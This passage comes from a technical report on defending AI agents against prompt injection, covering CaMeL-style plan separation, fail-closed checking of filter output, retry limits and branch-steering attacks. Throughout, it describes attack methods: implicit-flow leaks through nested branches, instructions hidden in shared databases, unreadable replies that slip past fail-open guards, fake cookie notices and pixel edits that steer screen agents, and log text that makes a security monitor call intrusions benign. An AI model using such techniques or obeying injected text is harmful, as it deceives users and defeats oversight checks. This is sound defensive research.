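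The proof assumes that the attacker can't see blocked requests. If an error message or a public log shows the text that the check blocked, the tagged agent leaks as well. Showing only the name of the blocked tool is harmless.

### When the plan branches on an answer

In Dongol's third agent, the plan sends the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the filter's answer. Both numbers are public constants in the program, so they pass the tag check. But the filter has read the notes, so a hijacked filter can reveal one bit of them through its answer.

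To close this channel, the interpreter has to treat everything inside an `if` as derived from the condition. Dongol models CaMeL's normal mode, which doesn't do this, and leaves its strict mode, which is designed to, for future work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show that such tracking is easy to get wrong. CaMeL's interpreter refuses to send an email from inside a branch that tests a secret account balance, but it can miss a roundabout version such as this:

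```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to=outsider, body="rich")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the program skips the assignment in the fourth line, so `rich` never receives a private tag even though its value reveals that the balance is above the threshold. A main model working from an honest request is unlikely to write this code, and an attacker can't edit the plan. The example matters mostly for the claim that CaMeL's tags guarantee secrecy for any program.

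Branches also let false data affect what the agent does, since a hijacked filter can choose which path in the plan the agent takes (branch steering). Garby and colleagues found an extreme case while testing CaMeL with its policies turned off. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The main model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, which let the file's author call any of them. This made the agent fully vulnerable to prompt injection again, even though the main model had never read the file.

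### When another agent reads the variable

An opaque variable hides its contents only from the model that wrote the plan. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents, all using GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent notifications. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing the job applicants, and the researchers hid an instruction in the database.

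The first two agents correctly kept the database text in a variable that their main models never saw. But the coordinator's program then joined the summary to the words "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" and passed the whole string to the notification agent. That agent's main model read the string, including the hidden instruction, as its user's request and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

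The researchers ran this test without policies. A policy on recipients might not have helped, because the notification agent would have treated the outside address as if its user had typed it. Garby and colleagues found a similar error in CaMeL's interpreter, where inserting an untrusted value into a string template made the result trusted.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so the second agent's main model also receives only a variable. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% probably understates the flaw, since an attack aimed at it worked easily. A reviewer should find every place where a program builds a string from a variable, and check that the string keeps its tags and that no model with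 tools receives it as an instruction.

### How much security CaMeL provides, and what it costs

According to Garby and colleagues, two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original tests on AgentDojo. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. The CaMeL paper puts such attacks outside its threat model. The other was an artefact of the scoring, because the agent quoted a hotel review word for word and the review contained the text that the benchmark searches for.

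Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL themselves, with and without its policies, on AgentDojo's Banking suite. Some runs under attack didn't finish, so the last column counts only those that did.

| Version of CaMeL | Model | Utility without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| With policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
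| With policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Separation stopped most of the attacks. In 97 of the suite's 144 pairs of user task and attack, the attacker needs an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain. The policies stopped the few attacks that remained, but nearly halved utility. Some of that loss is unavoidable under a strict policy. For example, a policy that never lets a file determine a payment must block the agent from paying a bill in a file, even when the user asks it to.

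*SecureClaw* (2026) found similar results in a wider test, which adapted CaMeL's released code to all of AgentDojo's original tests. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, which keeps the usual loop of calling a tool and reading the result, completed 59.

Policies cause only part of the lost utility, because some models also struggle to write a complete program in advance. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 tests with MiniMax-M2.7 in which CaMeL blocked the attack but also failed the user's task. In 4,706, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped. The model had usually written the part of the program that fetches information and left out the part that does what the user asked. Better models should narrow the gap, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version of CaMeL reduced the strongest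 models' utility only modestly.

A developer who can't accept this loss could keep the policies and drop the opaque variables. Progent, for example, lets the main model read everything but checks the name and arguments of each tool call against fixed rules. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites Progent's results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and utility without an attack fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. The main model still reads the attacker's words, so security depends entirely on whether the rules cover every harmful call.

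### Planning without reading the text

CaMeL has no good way to handle a data-dependent request such as "do everything on the list in Marta's email", because its main model has to plan before it can see the list.

FIDES, the Microsoft agent described earlier, lets the main model open a variable and read it. From then on, code marks the main model's whole context as untrusted, and the policies restrict what the model may do. Kolluri and colleagues built another agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. Before opening a variable, Prudentia's main model must explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.

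Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse the text, which makes it trusted. If Marta's list has ten items that each require a protected action, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But the user then has to judge the entire email, which could contain white text on a white background, so code should display exactly the plain text that the main model will receive rather than the formatted email.

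Replanning also uses many more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and measured a token overhead of 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version. The FIDES version calls the planner at every step with the full history, while CaMeL calls it once.

### Errors the main model can't read

A plan can also fail because of a value that the main model isn't allowed to read. Suppose the program expects a date and the filter returns "the Tuesday after the holiday". Code has to keep those words out of the error message, so the main model must repair its program without reading the value that caused the error.

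CaMeL censors error messages before the main model tries again. Garby and colleagues point out that this has no formal guarantee, since whether an attempt failed can depend on private data, and each retry can reveal another bit. Retries can also repeat actions. If a program sends an email and then crashes, the next attempt may send it again.

Their own agent, Randori, avoids both problems by having the main model first test its program on simulated tools with invented data, where it can safely read every error in full. Only the finished program runs on the real account. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the Banking tasks with its checks turned on, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

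Part of that utility comes from letting the main model endorse some data in advance, when it writes the plan. Without advance endorsement, utility fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. Both successful attacks depended on this endorsement. The user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file.

### Who writes the policies and answers the questions

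Someone has to write and maintain a policy for each tool. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, and admits he has trouble with such rules himself. Developers can set sensible defaults, but they don't know which suppliers a user deals with or who is allowed to see a contract.

If policies are too strict, users have to approve many requests. In 2023 Willison predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and the CaMeL paper also lists user fatigue as a limitation. An attacker who supplies a plausible address can then succeed if the user approves a single request without checking it.

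Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons are unfair to these designs, because many real agents already ask for approval before every consequential action. They propose a measure called TCR@*k*, the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals per task. Published results for CaMeL and FIDES are for *k* = 0, while the undefended agents in the same comparisons can do anything without asking, which is like having unlimited approvals.

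On AgentDojo, basic tag tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Prudentia, which tells the main model about the policies so that it can plan around them, reduced them by a factor of up to 1.9. These counts assume the user approves every protected action in a successful run without an attack. They don't measure whether a user would notice a bad request among the good ones.

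A reasonable default is for the email assistant to send a message without asking only if the user typed the recipient's address or already has it as a contact, and only if the recipient is allowed to read everything in the message. Otherwise, trusted code should show the user the full address, the text and the source of each value. "This address comes from an email you received today" gives the user a better chance of catching a false contact than "Send this message?"

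## Checking the filter's output in code and failing closed

Delete-only filters, schemas and opaque variables all depend on trusted code to recognise acceptable replies from the filter and handle every other reply safely. To do this, the code has to fail closed, which means withholding the content or action when something goes wrong. If it fails open and lets the content or action through, an attacker who can't pass a check may only need to break the check.

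### The checks in order

Trusted code could check the three-field email form described earlier like this:

```
function check(reply, source):
    if reply is late, cut off, a refusal or over 2,000 bytes: FAIL
    form = strict_parse(reply)         // the whole reply, or FAIL
    if the fields are not exactly needs_reply, topic, days_left: FAIL
    if any field has the wrong type: FAIL
    if topic is not in TOPICS: FAIL
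    if days_left is not null:
        if days_left is not in 0..90: FAIL
        if today + days_left is not in dates_found(source): FAIL
    return CheckedForm(needs_reply, topic, days_left)

function describe(n, source):
    repeat at most twice, within 20 seconds in total:
        result = check(call_filter(source), source)
        if result is a CheckedForm: return template(n, result)
    return "Message " + n + ": unavailable"
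```

FAIL means that `check` stops at once and returns no form.

The size and time limits come first because a very long reply can slow down every later step. Code should stop reading at the limit and reject the entire reply, rather than use the part already read. Suppose a delete-only filter replies "3, 7, 12" and code cuts off the last character, leaving "3, 7, 1". Code then deletes sentence 1, which was harmless, and keeps sentence 12, which may contain the injection.

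The parser should accept a reply only if the whole reply is one valid object. Many programs instead search the reply for a part they can use. Codewhale, a coding agent, runs Python code from a model's reply if a certain marker appears anywhere in it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* describes a test in which the model refused a request and mentioned the marker in its explanation. Codewhale then ran two fragments of the explanation as Python.

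Next, code confirms that the object has exactly the fields in the schema and that each value is in range or on the permitted list. That list must be the one for the current call. In all five test runs of JARVIS, a general-purpose agent, the model named a tool that was not among the candidates it had been offered. The name was in the full tool catalogue, so a check against the catalogue would not have caught the mistake.

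A value can fit the schema and still be invented, so code then compares it with the source text. In the example, code looks for dates in the email and rejects the form if none matches the filter's deadline. For a price, code can require the same number to appear in the invoice. It has to match the entire number, because "1500" also appears inside "15000". For a delete-only filter that returns text, this step is the subsequence check.

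The code can't check some fields, such as the topic, because the source has nothing definite to compare them with. An ordinary date parser can't interpret "the Tuesday after the holiday", so the code above would reject some correct forms. The developer could instead let the form through with a fixed note that the deadline is unconfirmed. Either way, this check catches only values that the filter invented. It doesn't catch a false date that the sender wrote, or a filter that picks the wrong one of two real dates.

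Finally, code fills in its own template from the checked form and never uses the raw reply. The programming language can help enforce this. If `template` accepts only a `CheckedForm`, and only `check` can create one, a programmer can't pass in the raw reply by mistake. Code should also parse the reply only once, because two parsers can interpret the same text differently, and the code may then check one value and use another.

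Developers can log the filter's raw reply, but no model should read that log. A coding agent that opened the log to investigate an error would receive everything the checks had kept out.

### What to do when a check fails

Each kind of failure has a response that looks helpful but defeats the check.

| Failure | Response that looks helpful | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Pass on the original email | Withhold the email; retry if time remains |
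| Empty reply | Assume that the filter found nothing wrong | Withhold the email; retry once |
| Refusal | Show the refusal to the main model | Withhold the email and the refusal; don't retry |
| Malformed output | Use the part that parses | Reject the whole reply; retry once |
| Unknown value | Substitute the closest permitted value | Reject the whole form; retry once |
| Everything deleted | Restore the original, or part of it | Pass on no text from the email |

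In every case, trusted code should also notify the user that the assistant couldn't process the message, so the user can open it in the mail program. Otherwise a supplier's invoice could go unnoticed.

Substituting a default value is risky too, because the safe default depends on how the answer is used. "No" is safe for "May the assistant pay this invoice?" but dangerous for "Does this message cancel the order?" If the filter's output for an email fails the check and the code records `needs_reply = false`, the assistant silently leaves that email off the user's list. A separate "unavailable" status avoids this, but later code has to handle it explicitly. If the status is stored as a missing value, many programming languages will treat it as false in an `if` statement, which has the same effect as defaulting to "no".

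### Why retries need a limit

Many invalid replies are accidents, and a second attempt will often fix them. If an honest filter fails 2% of the time and its failures are independent, two attempts reduce the failure rate to 0.04%. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because an email that causes one invalid reply may well cause another.

A retry also gives a hostile email another chance. Suppose an email makes the filter return a valid form with the attacker's values 5% of the time, and an invalid reply the rest of the time. With *k* attempts, the attack succeeds with probability

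1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 5% for one attempt, 14% for three and 64% for twenty. Without a limit, it succeeds eventually, and one email can occupy the filter until then.

Published designs set small limits on repeated checks. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that checks each proposed tool call before running it and plans again if the check fails. They allow at most three checks for the same call, to prevent endless replanning. A model makes those checks, so an attacker might persuade it on a later attempt. Ordinary code always returns the same result for the same reply, but the filter can still write a different reply.

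The retry should repeat the original request, perhaps with a fixed reminder to return a valid form. If it quoted the rejected reply, the next call would contain text that the attacker may have written.

### Why the main model gets a fixed code

An error message that quotes the rejected value passes the filter's words to the main model, so the main model should get only a fixed line, such as "Message 7: unavailable".

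Using more error codes also lets a hijacked filter pass more information to the main model. If the filter answers yes or no and the checking code returns the same error for every failure, the main model can receive three possible outputs, or about 1.6 bits. With a separate error code for each of the six failures in the table, there are eight possible outputs, or 3 bits, and a hijacked filter can produce most of them by failing in different ways. The main model rarely needs to know why the filter failed, because it can't repair it.

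Developers need to know why a check rejected the filter's output. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate that checks the planned actions of a robot controlled by a language model. The gate records fixed reason codes, such as "EXPIRED" and "OBJECT_OUT_OF_SCOPE", which help explain a rejection afterwards. The same codes can help an attacker identify which check to target. Chepuri and Srivastava propose testing for this by comparing attackers who know the codes with attackers who see only whether the robot acted.

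### How 40 agent systems check their models

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* examined how well existing programs check what models return. The researchers selected 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, with 13.4 million lines of code in four programming languages. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, found 1,226 places that might call a model. Sorting out wrapper functions reduced these to 496 call sites. The researchers then divided the models' replies into 917 separate outputs and traced where each program used them.

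Reading the code shows which checks exist, but not which ones are missing. The researchers therefore needed a standard that didn't come from the code, and used four AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to produce one:

1. The first agent read each call site and described what the call had to achieve, without copying the existing checks.
2. The second saw only that description. It wrote an "expected contract", the list of conditions that the program should enforce before the call, in the prompt and after the reply.
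3. The third saw only the code and listed the conditions that the program did enforce.
4. The fourth compared the two lists.

Two of the paper's authors reviewed the results independently, and a third settled disagreements. Together they made 17,428 judgments. When they reviewed the expected contracts, they couldn't see the code either.

Of the 917 outputs, 71% go only to the program or to other models, so no person reads them before they take effect. Of all the outputs, 48% can determine which operations the program runs or are themselves run as code. For these, a check has to catch any strange reply that a person would notice immediately.

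Code checks something both before and after the call at 82% of the call sites, but only 26 of the 492 sites that the researchers could assess (5.3%) meet their whole expected contract. The median site meets one third of its contract.

Most of the checks after a model call keep the program running rather than restrict what it accepts. The researchers counted 557 that extract or tidy up the usable part of a reply, and 479 that handle errors or retry. Only 114 compare a value with a permitted list or range. In 268 cases, the program relied on the prompt to enforce a simple formal rule that code could have checked. TradingAgents, a system for financial analysis, asks its model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

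The 5.3% figure uses a demanding standard. A site fails if it misses a single condition, and each task a call performs typically has four. A model wrote the standard and people reviewed it, but other analysts might have asked for less. The researchers also judged that only 114 of the 1,697 gaps they found, or 7%, would break or narrow an attack if developers closed them. Those 114 came from 60 distinct flaws, and the researchers triggered 38 of them in tests.

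Small code patches, from 1 to 366 lines long, stopped the original attack for all 38 of these flaws. They also stopped a variant of the attack in 35 cases and closed every known route in 23. The researchers also tried three fixes that only labelled text as untrusted in the prompt. One removed the attack's effect and one changed nothing. In the third case, the attack had no effect even without the label.

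### Two checks that approve by default

In the study, a verdict is "conflicting" when a program permits exactly what its expected contract forbids. Of the 130 conflicting verdicts, 57 (44%) came from fail-open handling, in which the program replaces a failure with a default or passes it on as a normal result.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional policy enforcer that uses a model to check whether each proposed tool call complies with a security policy before the tool runs. The model must return one of three decisions: allow, deny or ask the user. If the tool has no policy, the model still checks the call, but against an empty policy.

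Five of the function's six return paths allow the call. The function allows it when the reply is empty, when the reply doesn't parse, and when the request fails. Only a reply that parses can block a call. An attacker can therefore get a dangerous call through by making the model's reply unreadable, without having to convince the model that the call is safe.

Later in the same program, two other guards block the call if a checker throws an error, but they never take effect because the enforcer has already turned each failure into an ordinary approval. The program would have been safer without the enforcer's error handling, because the failures would then have reached those guards.

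STORM, which writes long articles on topics that users suggest, has a simpler version of the problem. It prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and to answer "Yes." or begin with "No." and give a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies "no" in lower case or refuses with something like "I can't help with that". The function has an exception handler that rejects the topic, but an unexpected reply doesn't raise an exception.

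Reversing the test fixes it:

```
if reply is exactly "Yes.": approve
otherwise: reject
```

This version will reject a "Yes" without its full stop, but a developer will probably notice that on the first day because legitimate topics will stop working. The original mistake is much harder to notice because a wrongly approved topic looks like any other.

Fail-open handling was rarely the decisive flaw in the attacks the researchers tested. They found 146 such gaps, 23 of them on outputs an attacker could exploit, but fixing them would have narrowed an attack in only one case. Unchecked actions mattered more. Of the 26 exploitable gaps in which a program ran whatever action the model proposed, 23 were part of the attack. The screening excluded flaws that need a non-default setting, which presumably removed the Gemini CLI enforcer. A developer with little time should therefore first check actions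 and values against a permitted list, then look for failures that count as approval.

A check's result also has to determine whether the action runs. In Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers, the policy engine correctly denied a click in every test run, but the code that performed the clicks never read its decision. SWE-agent, a coding agent, enforces a limit of one action per reply in only one of its parsers. This is easier to ensure if every reply goes through the same function, as in the pseudocode above, and nothing else can write to the main model's context.

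### Fallbacks that look harmless

Developers usually add a fallback to keep an application working, and may not think of it as part of the security design. The most dangerous fallback passes the original text to the main model when the filter fails. An attacker can then try to bypass the filter by writing an email that it can't process.

Correcting a value can be just as risky. Chepuri and Srivastava require the code that standardises a robot's actions to reject an unknown object or ask about it, and never silently replace it with the nearest known one. The same applies to numbers. If a user has 40 suppliers and the filter returns supplier 41, code that lowers the number to 40 may cause the assistant to pay the last supplier on the list.

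If the usual filter is unavailable and trusted code switches to a backup model from another supplier, the backup may return refusals or errors in a different format. Its replies need the same checks, and the developer has to test the switch separately because it seldom happens.

The sentence-deleting filter SONAR keeps the least suspicious sentence if it has marked all of them for removal. Datta and colleagues reason that attackers usually hide an injection inside otherwise harmless text, so at least one sentence is probably useful, and keeping it lets the main model continue with the task instead of receiving an empty input. SONAR needed this fallback for fewer than 6.2% of the prompts in their evaluation.

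That reasoning suits a web page where someone has added a hostile comment, but not an email, because the sender writes all of it. If every sentence belongs to the attack, the least suspicious one still comes from the attacker. By the same rule, a one-sentence text always passes, because the algorithm marks that sentence and then restores it, so a one-line email telling the assistant to forward the mailbox would reach the main model intact.

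SONAR's fallback could also apply quite often. A rate of 6.2% is about one prompt in 16, and an attacker can write text to trigger it. In an agent with tools, it is safer to pass on nothing and tell the user that the filter removed the whole message. The fallback is more reasonable when the main model has no tools and only answers the person who asked.

### Checking for known secrets

Trusted code can also check what a model sends out. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. A second model tried to extract them, writing ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds and revising its most successful attempts after each one.

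Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both the attacker and the chatbot, with its built-in safety filters turned off. The researchers scored leaks from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name and phrases from its prompt. Every defence that relied on instructions or markers in the prompt had a leak score of 0.9 or more within 277 rounds. An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a model-based classifier lasted 39 rounds.

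The output filter was code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though the six runs of 5,000 they describe add up to 30,000. When they removed this filter from a version that combined all the defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The highest score was 0.1, too low for any reply to have included a complete secret.

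The test found zero leaks, but the filter and the scoring both search only for exact text. The filter blocked any reply that contained a secret word for word. If the model encoded the secret or spelled it out letter by letter, both the filter and the scoring would miss it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The test therefore can't rule out leaks in other forms, though it does show that an attacker's prompts can't stop a text search from blocking an exact match. Most of the paper's authors also work for Swept AI, which sells the kind of testing the paper recommends.

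This check works only for what the developer can list in advance. The email assistant's trusted code could search outgoing messages for its own access keys or the user's account numbers, but the developer couldn't list every confidential fact in a mailbox or every sentence that might act as an instruction. A list of forbidden text is therefore a poor substitute for a schema, which specifies what may pass and rejects the rest. The list is still worth having as a final check on messages that leave the system. It is better still to keep secrets out of prompts and let a separate service use them, as Deep and colleagues recommend.

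### The cost of failing closed

Failing closed makes an application less available. In an example from Chepuri and Srivastava, a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to Station 101. On the way, its camera captures a notice saying that the station has closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be malicious, outdated or true. AuthGuard-R rejects the new destination because the operator authorised only Station 101, with a digital signature that AuthGuard-R can verify. If the notice is true, the medicine has to wait until the operator signs a new order.

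In a preliminary test with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, the robot's planner followed an injected change in 109 of 240 attempts, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. A correct comparison with a signed order should reject them all, and the test provides little evidence about how often the gate would delay legitimate work. Chepuri and Srivastava plan to test attacks alongside genuine, signed changes of the same kind, so that a gate can't score well by refusing every change.

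An attacker can also cause refusals deliberately. False warnings could keep the robot stopped, even though each stop is safe on its own. Someone could also send the email assistant a message that the filter always refuses to process. This does little harm if it blocks only the attacker's own message, but if the filter reads 50 emails in one call, that message can block the other 49. Similarly, one hostile comment in a shared document could cause the filter to reject the whole text. This is another reason to process each author's text separately. When one part fails, trusted code should continue with the rest of the task.

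Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that attackers can also overload the guard model itself. They found that limiting how much the guard may write only changes the result of the attack. The system skips the check if it fails open, and users lose service if it fails closed.

AuthGuard-R's gate fails closed for every action that reaches it, and a separate policy covers emergencies and availability. AuthGuard-R doesn't claim to prevent denial of service. The gate and an emergency controller are among the system's trusted components. The planner, signs that the camera reads and ordinary speech are untrusted, so none of them can grant the robot new powers by announcing an emergency. Keeping the emergency policy outside the gate is useful because an exception inside it, such as "allow the action if the message is urgent", would give attackers an obvious phrase to include.

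If an email assistant's filter fails, trusted code can show the message to the user as plain text and keep it out of the main model's context. This needs no model, so it still works when the filter's supplier has an outage. The assistant becomes less helpful, but the user can still read urgent mail and answer it in the mail program's ordinary reply window.

When the system fails closed, the user has to open by hand each email the filter fails on. For someone who receives 200 emails a day, that means two emails at a 1% failure rate and 20 at 10%. At the higher rate, the developer will come under pressure to loosen the checks. Trusted code should count failures by type and by sender so the developer can see the cause. If most failures come from one harmless newsletter with an unusual date format, the developer can fix them by extending the date parser, without letting the original text through.

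## Attacks that succeed without inserting any instruction

Even if all replies pass every check and no outsider's instruction reaches the main model, an attacker can still supply false facts, hide true ones, or cause a legitimate plan to take a harmful course.

### False values in valid fields

*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (2025), a version of Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues' paper on typed fields, gives an example that its method doesn't cover. An attacker posts many negative messages about a company to mislead an application that monitors social media to trade stocks. The researchers consider this arguably distinct from prompt injection, but still harmful.

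Suppose the filter reads each post and returns an integer from −5 to 5 for the post's opinion of the company. A post falsely claiming that the company is about to collapse gets −5, which is the correct score. The integer is in range and nobody has hijacked the filter, but the main model still sells the shares. A stricter schema for the filter's output wouldn't prevent this, because the false claim comes from the post itself.

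A median helps only while most posts are honest. Jacob and colleagues assume that most reviews their shopping agent reads contain no injection, but a fake review can lower the score without one. Their agent also gives the main model the number of reviews, so that it can treat small samples cautiously.

Trading agents are a good test of this problem because their job is to act on news. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) points out that a made-up report of a chief executive's arrest is exactly what such an agent is instructed to act on. The agents in that study responded to superficial signs of credibility rather than verifiable evidence. An attack's success also depended on what the agent was about to do. A fake panel of market indicators worked in 91% of cases against an agent about to hold its shares, but in only 12% against one about to buy.

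*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that both checks where a news item came from and compares it with other sources. Three language models sold their whole positions in response to a fake headline, and did the same with past hoaxes, including the false press release that crashed Emulex's shares in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made these decisions, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Automatic halts and fixed loss limits outside the model removed the effect, but none of the seven designs with published code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

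A fixed procedure can also limit the damage. *TradeTrap* (2025) gave two trading agents false news and social media posts in place of the real ones, and left the price data unchanged. The "adaptive" agent's results swung widely. The "procedural" agent, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, kept its holdings diversified and stayed close to its normal results over a month. It still based its decisions on the false stories, but the procedure limited how much those decisions could cost.

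The email assistant's developer can apply the same lesson to payments. Code can compare the account number in an invoice with the one on file for that supplier, and require the user's approval for any change. It can also cap the amount the assistant may pay in a day, which limits the loss even when false information goes undetected.

The filter itself can also produce a false value. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini could identify malicious entries in security logs. These logs record whatever an intruder types into a web address or username, so an intruder can insert text that the model will read. Each test used 120 malicious entries with attack text added and 80 harmless ones.

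When the prompt contained no defence, attack text that claimed to come from someone in authority made the model mark 68% of malicious entries as benign. A prompt that labelled the fields as untrusted data reduced this to 15%. When the researchers kept that prompt and also limited the output to fixed labels such as "benign", "suspicious" and "malicious", the rate rose to 33%. They suggest that with fewer possible answers, the model's deference to the false authority leads it to choose "benign" more often.

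That explanation is uncertain, and the test covers one small model and artificial logs, so fixed labels may not make things worse in general. But they didn't prevent a false label in this test. The attack text contained an instruction, which only the filter read. A main model would have seen only one permitted word, carrying at most 1.6 bits, which was enough to hide an intrusion.

### Leaving out the sentence that matters

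Consider this honest email from a supplier:

> We offered you 500 units at €40 each. Delivery takes two weeks. We withdrew this offer on 1 October. Our new price list will follow on Monday.

If a delete-only filter removes the third sentence, where the supplier withdraws the offer, the main model reads what looks like an open offer and may place an order. The remaining sentences keep their original wording, order and meaning, so the output passes the subsequence check. Using larger segments doesn't reliably help, because the supplier might have put the withdrawal in its own paragraph.

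The supplier has no reason to attack its own email, but the filter could drop the sentence by mistake or because someone has tampered with the filter. Calling the filter separately for each author stops an injection in a message quoted further down the thread from causing the deletion, but it doesn't prevent mistakes or tampering.

With a schema, the omission can happen even if the filter works perfectly. A form with fields for the price, quantity and delivery time has nowhere to record that the supplier withdrew the offer. The developer could add a required field called `offer_status`, with the values "open", "withdrawn" and "unclear". The filter could still fill in this field falsely, but the developer would know which field to check before the assistant orders anything.

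Pandey and Bhujang also asked GPT-4o-mini to summarise the log entries. When an entry contained text that imitated the log's own structure, 96% of the summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Hardly any of these summaries explicitly called the entry benign, so a monitor checking only for that verdict would have missed nearly all of them. Limiting the model to prepared templates reduced the rate to 38% but not to zero, because the model could still pick a reassuring template.

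Deletion can do harm even without an attacker. *AGORA* (2026) examined compression methods that shorten an agent's context by removing the tokens that are easiest to predict. The agents' performance collapsed in all 17 combinations of method, model and environment. The methods had removed item identifiers, brackets and action verbs, which are easy to predict from ordinary text but essential for choosing an action. This is evidence mainly against deleting single tokens. A model that deletes whole sentences based on their relevance to a stated question should do better.

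Trusted code can make a harmful omission less likely. It could keep every sentence that contains a word such as "withdraw", "cancel" or "unless", although such a list will miss other wordings and needs a version for each language. Code can also show the user the whole original email before the assistant accepts an offer or makes any other binding commitment. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields that support a harmless verdict, which helps a reviewer check the basis for the verdict but doesn't show what the model ignored.

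### Control-flow and data-flow integrity

How much harm a false or missing fact does depends on what the agent's plan does with it. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, use two properties to describe this:

- **Control-flow integrity** means that every action the agent takes belongs to a plan authorised in advance and derived from the user's request.
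- **Data-flow integrity** means that untrusted data can't influence which authorised branch the agent takes, or set the parameters that matter for security, such as the payee of a transfer.

In branch steering, an attacker uses false data to control which branch of a plan the assistant follows. Suppose the user tells the assistant to pay an invoice if the courier's website shows that the goods have arrived, and otherwise to ask the supplier for a new date. The plan has a branch for each case. Someone who can post a false delivery notice on that website can make the assistant pay. The assistant still has control-flow integrity because the payment is in the plan, but it lacks data-flow integrity because the false notice determined which branch it followed.

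Taken literally, data-flow integrity would rule out this plan, because the plan lets an outside website decide whether the assistant pays. A useful agent often has to let untrusted data choose a branch, but code can limit the harm each branch can cause.

### Why agents that use a screen need many branches

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* introduced branch steering while adapting the dual LLM pattern to agents that click and type on a screen. Since the main model plans before any model has looked at the screen, it must include a branch for every notice, login page or missing button it can foresee. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while the plans for screen tasks averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches.

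The filter in this design is a model that reads screenshots and reports what is on the screen and where to click. Policies like CaMeL's are hard to write for an agent that acts by clicking, because the same call can open a harmless tab or confirm a bank transfer, depending on what is at that position.

In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. Closing cookie notices is a routine step in almost any plan for using a website, so the agent queried the filter for the notice's position and clicked on the advertisement, which took it to the attacker's site. In another, small changes to an advertisement's pixels made the filter return the position the attacker wanted, along with a plausible explanation.

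The researchers tried two checks. The first compared the filter's answer with the page's underlying structure, and caught the fake notice in simple static banners but not in a more flexible kind of banner. The second had independent models confirm the answer, but they struggled to tell fake cookie notices from real ones without also rejecting legitimate clicks. The pixel attack got past both. Extra models are therefore weak protection against false data, much as they are against injected instructions.

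The fixed plan still makes some attacks hard. An attacker would need several false answers at the right moments to steer a bank transfer, but only one to attack a routine step that appears in almost every plan.

### How STEER-Bench measures branch steering

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench to measure these attacks. It has 101 tasks in 9 domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to a patient's dose. Some tasks appear in several configurations, which gives 199 attack tests and 138 tests without an attack. The tasks use four page layouts, so the results don't depend on a single design.

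Agents in the benchmark can act through web pages or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets services offer tools to agents. The researchers ran three systems. The standard agent is a single model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, that reads the screen and chooses each action. The plain dual LLM agent adds GPT-5 as the planner and uses UI-TARS only to read the screen and carry out steps. COBRA, the researchers' defence, uses the same two models and adds limits to each branch.

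Branch steering succeeded in 94.4% of cases against the standard agent and 89.5% against the plain dual LLM agent. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks. The table's last column gives the rate when the researchers turned off only the COBRA protection that each group of attacks was meant to test.

| What the attack tries to do | Attack tests | Standard agent | Plain dual LLM | COBRA with one protection off |
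|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a value in a permitted request | 26 | 96% | 96% | 100% |
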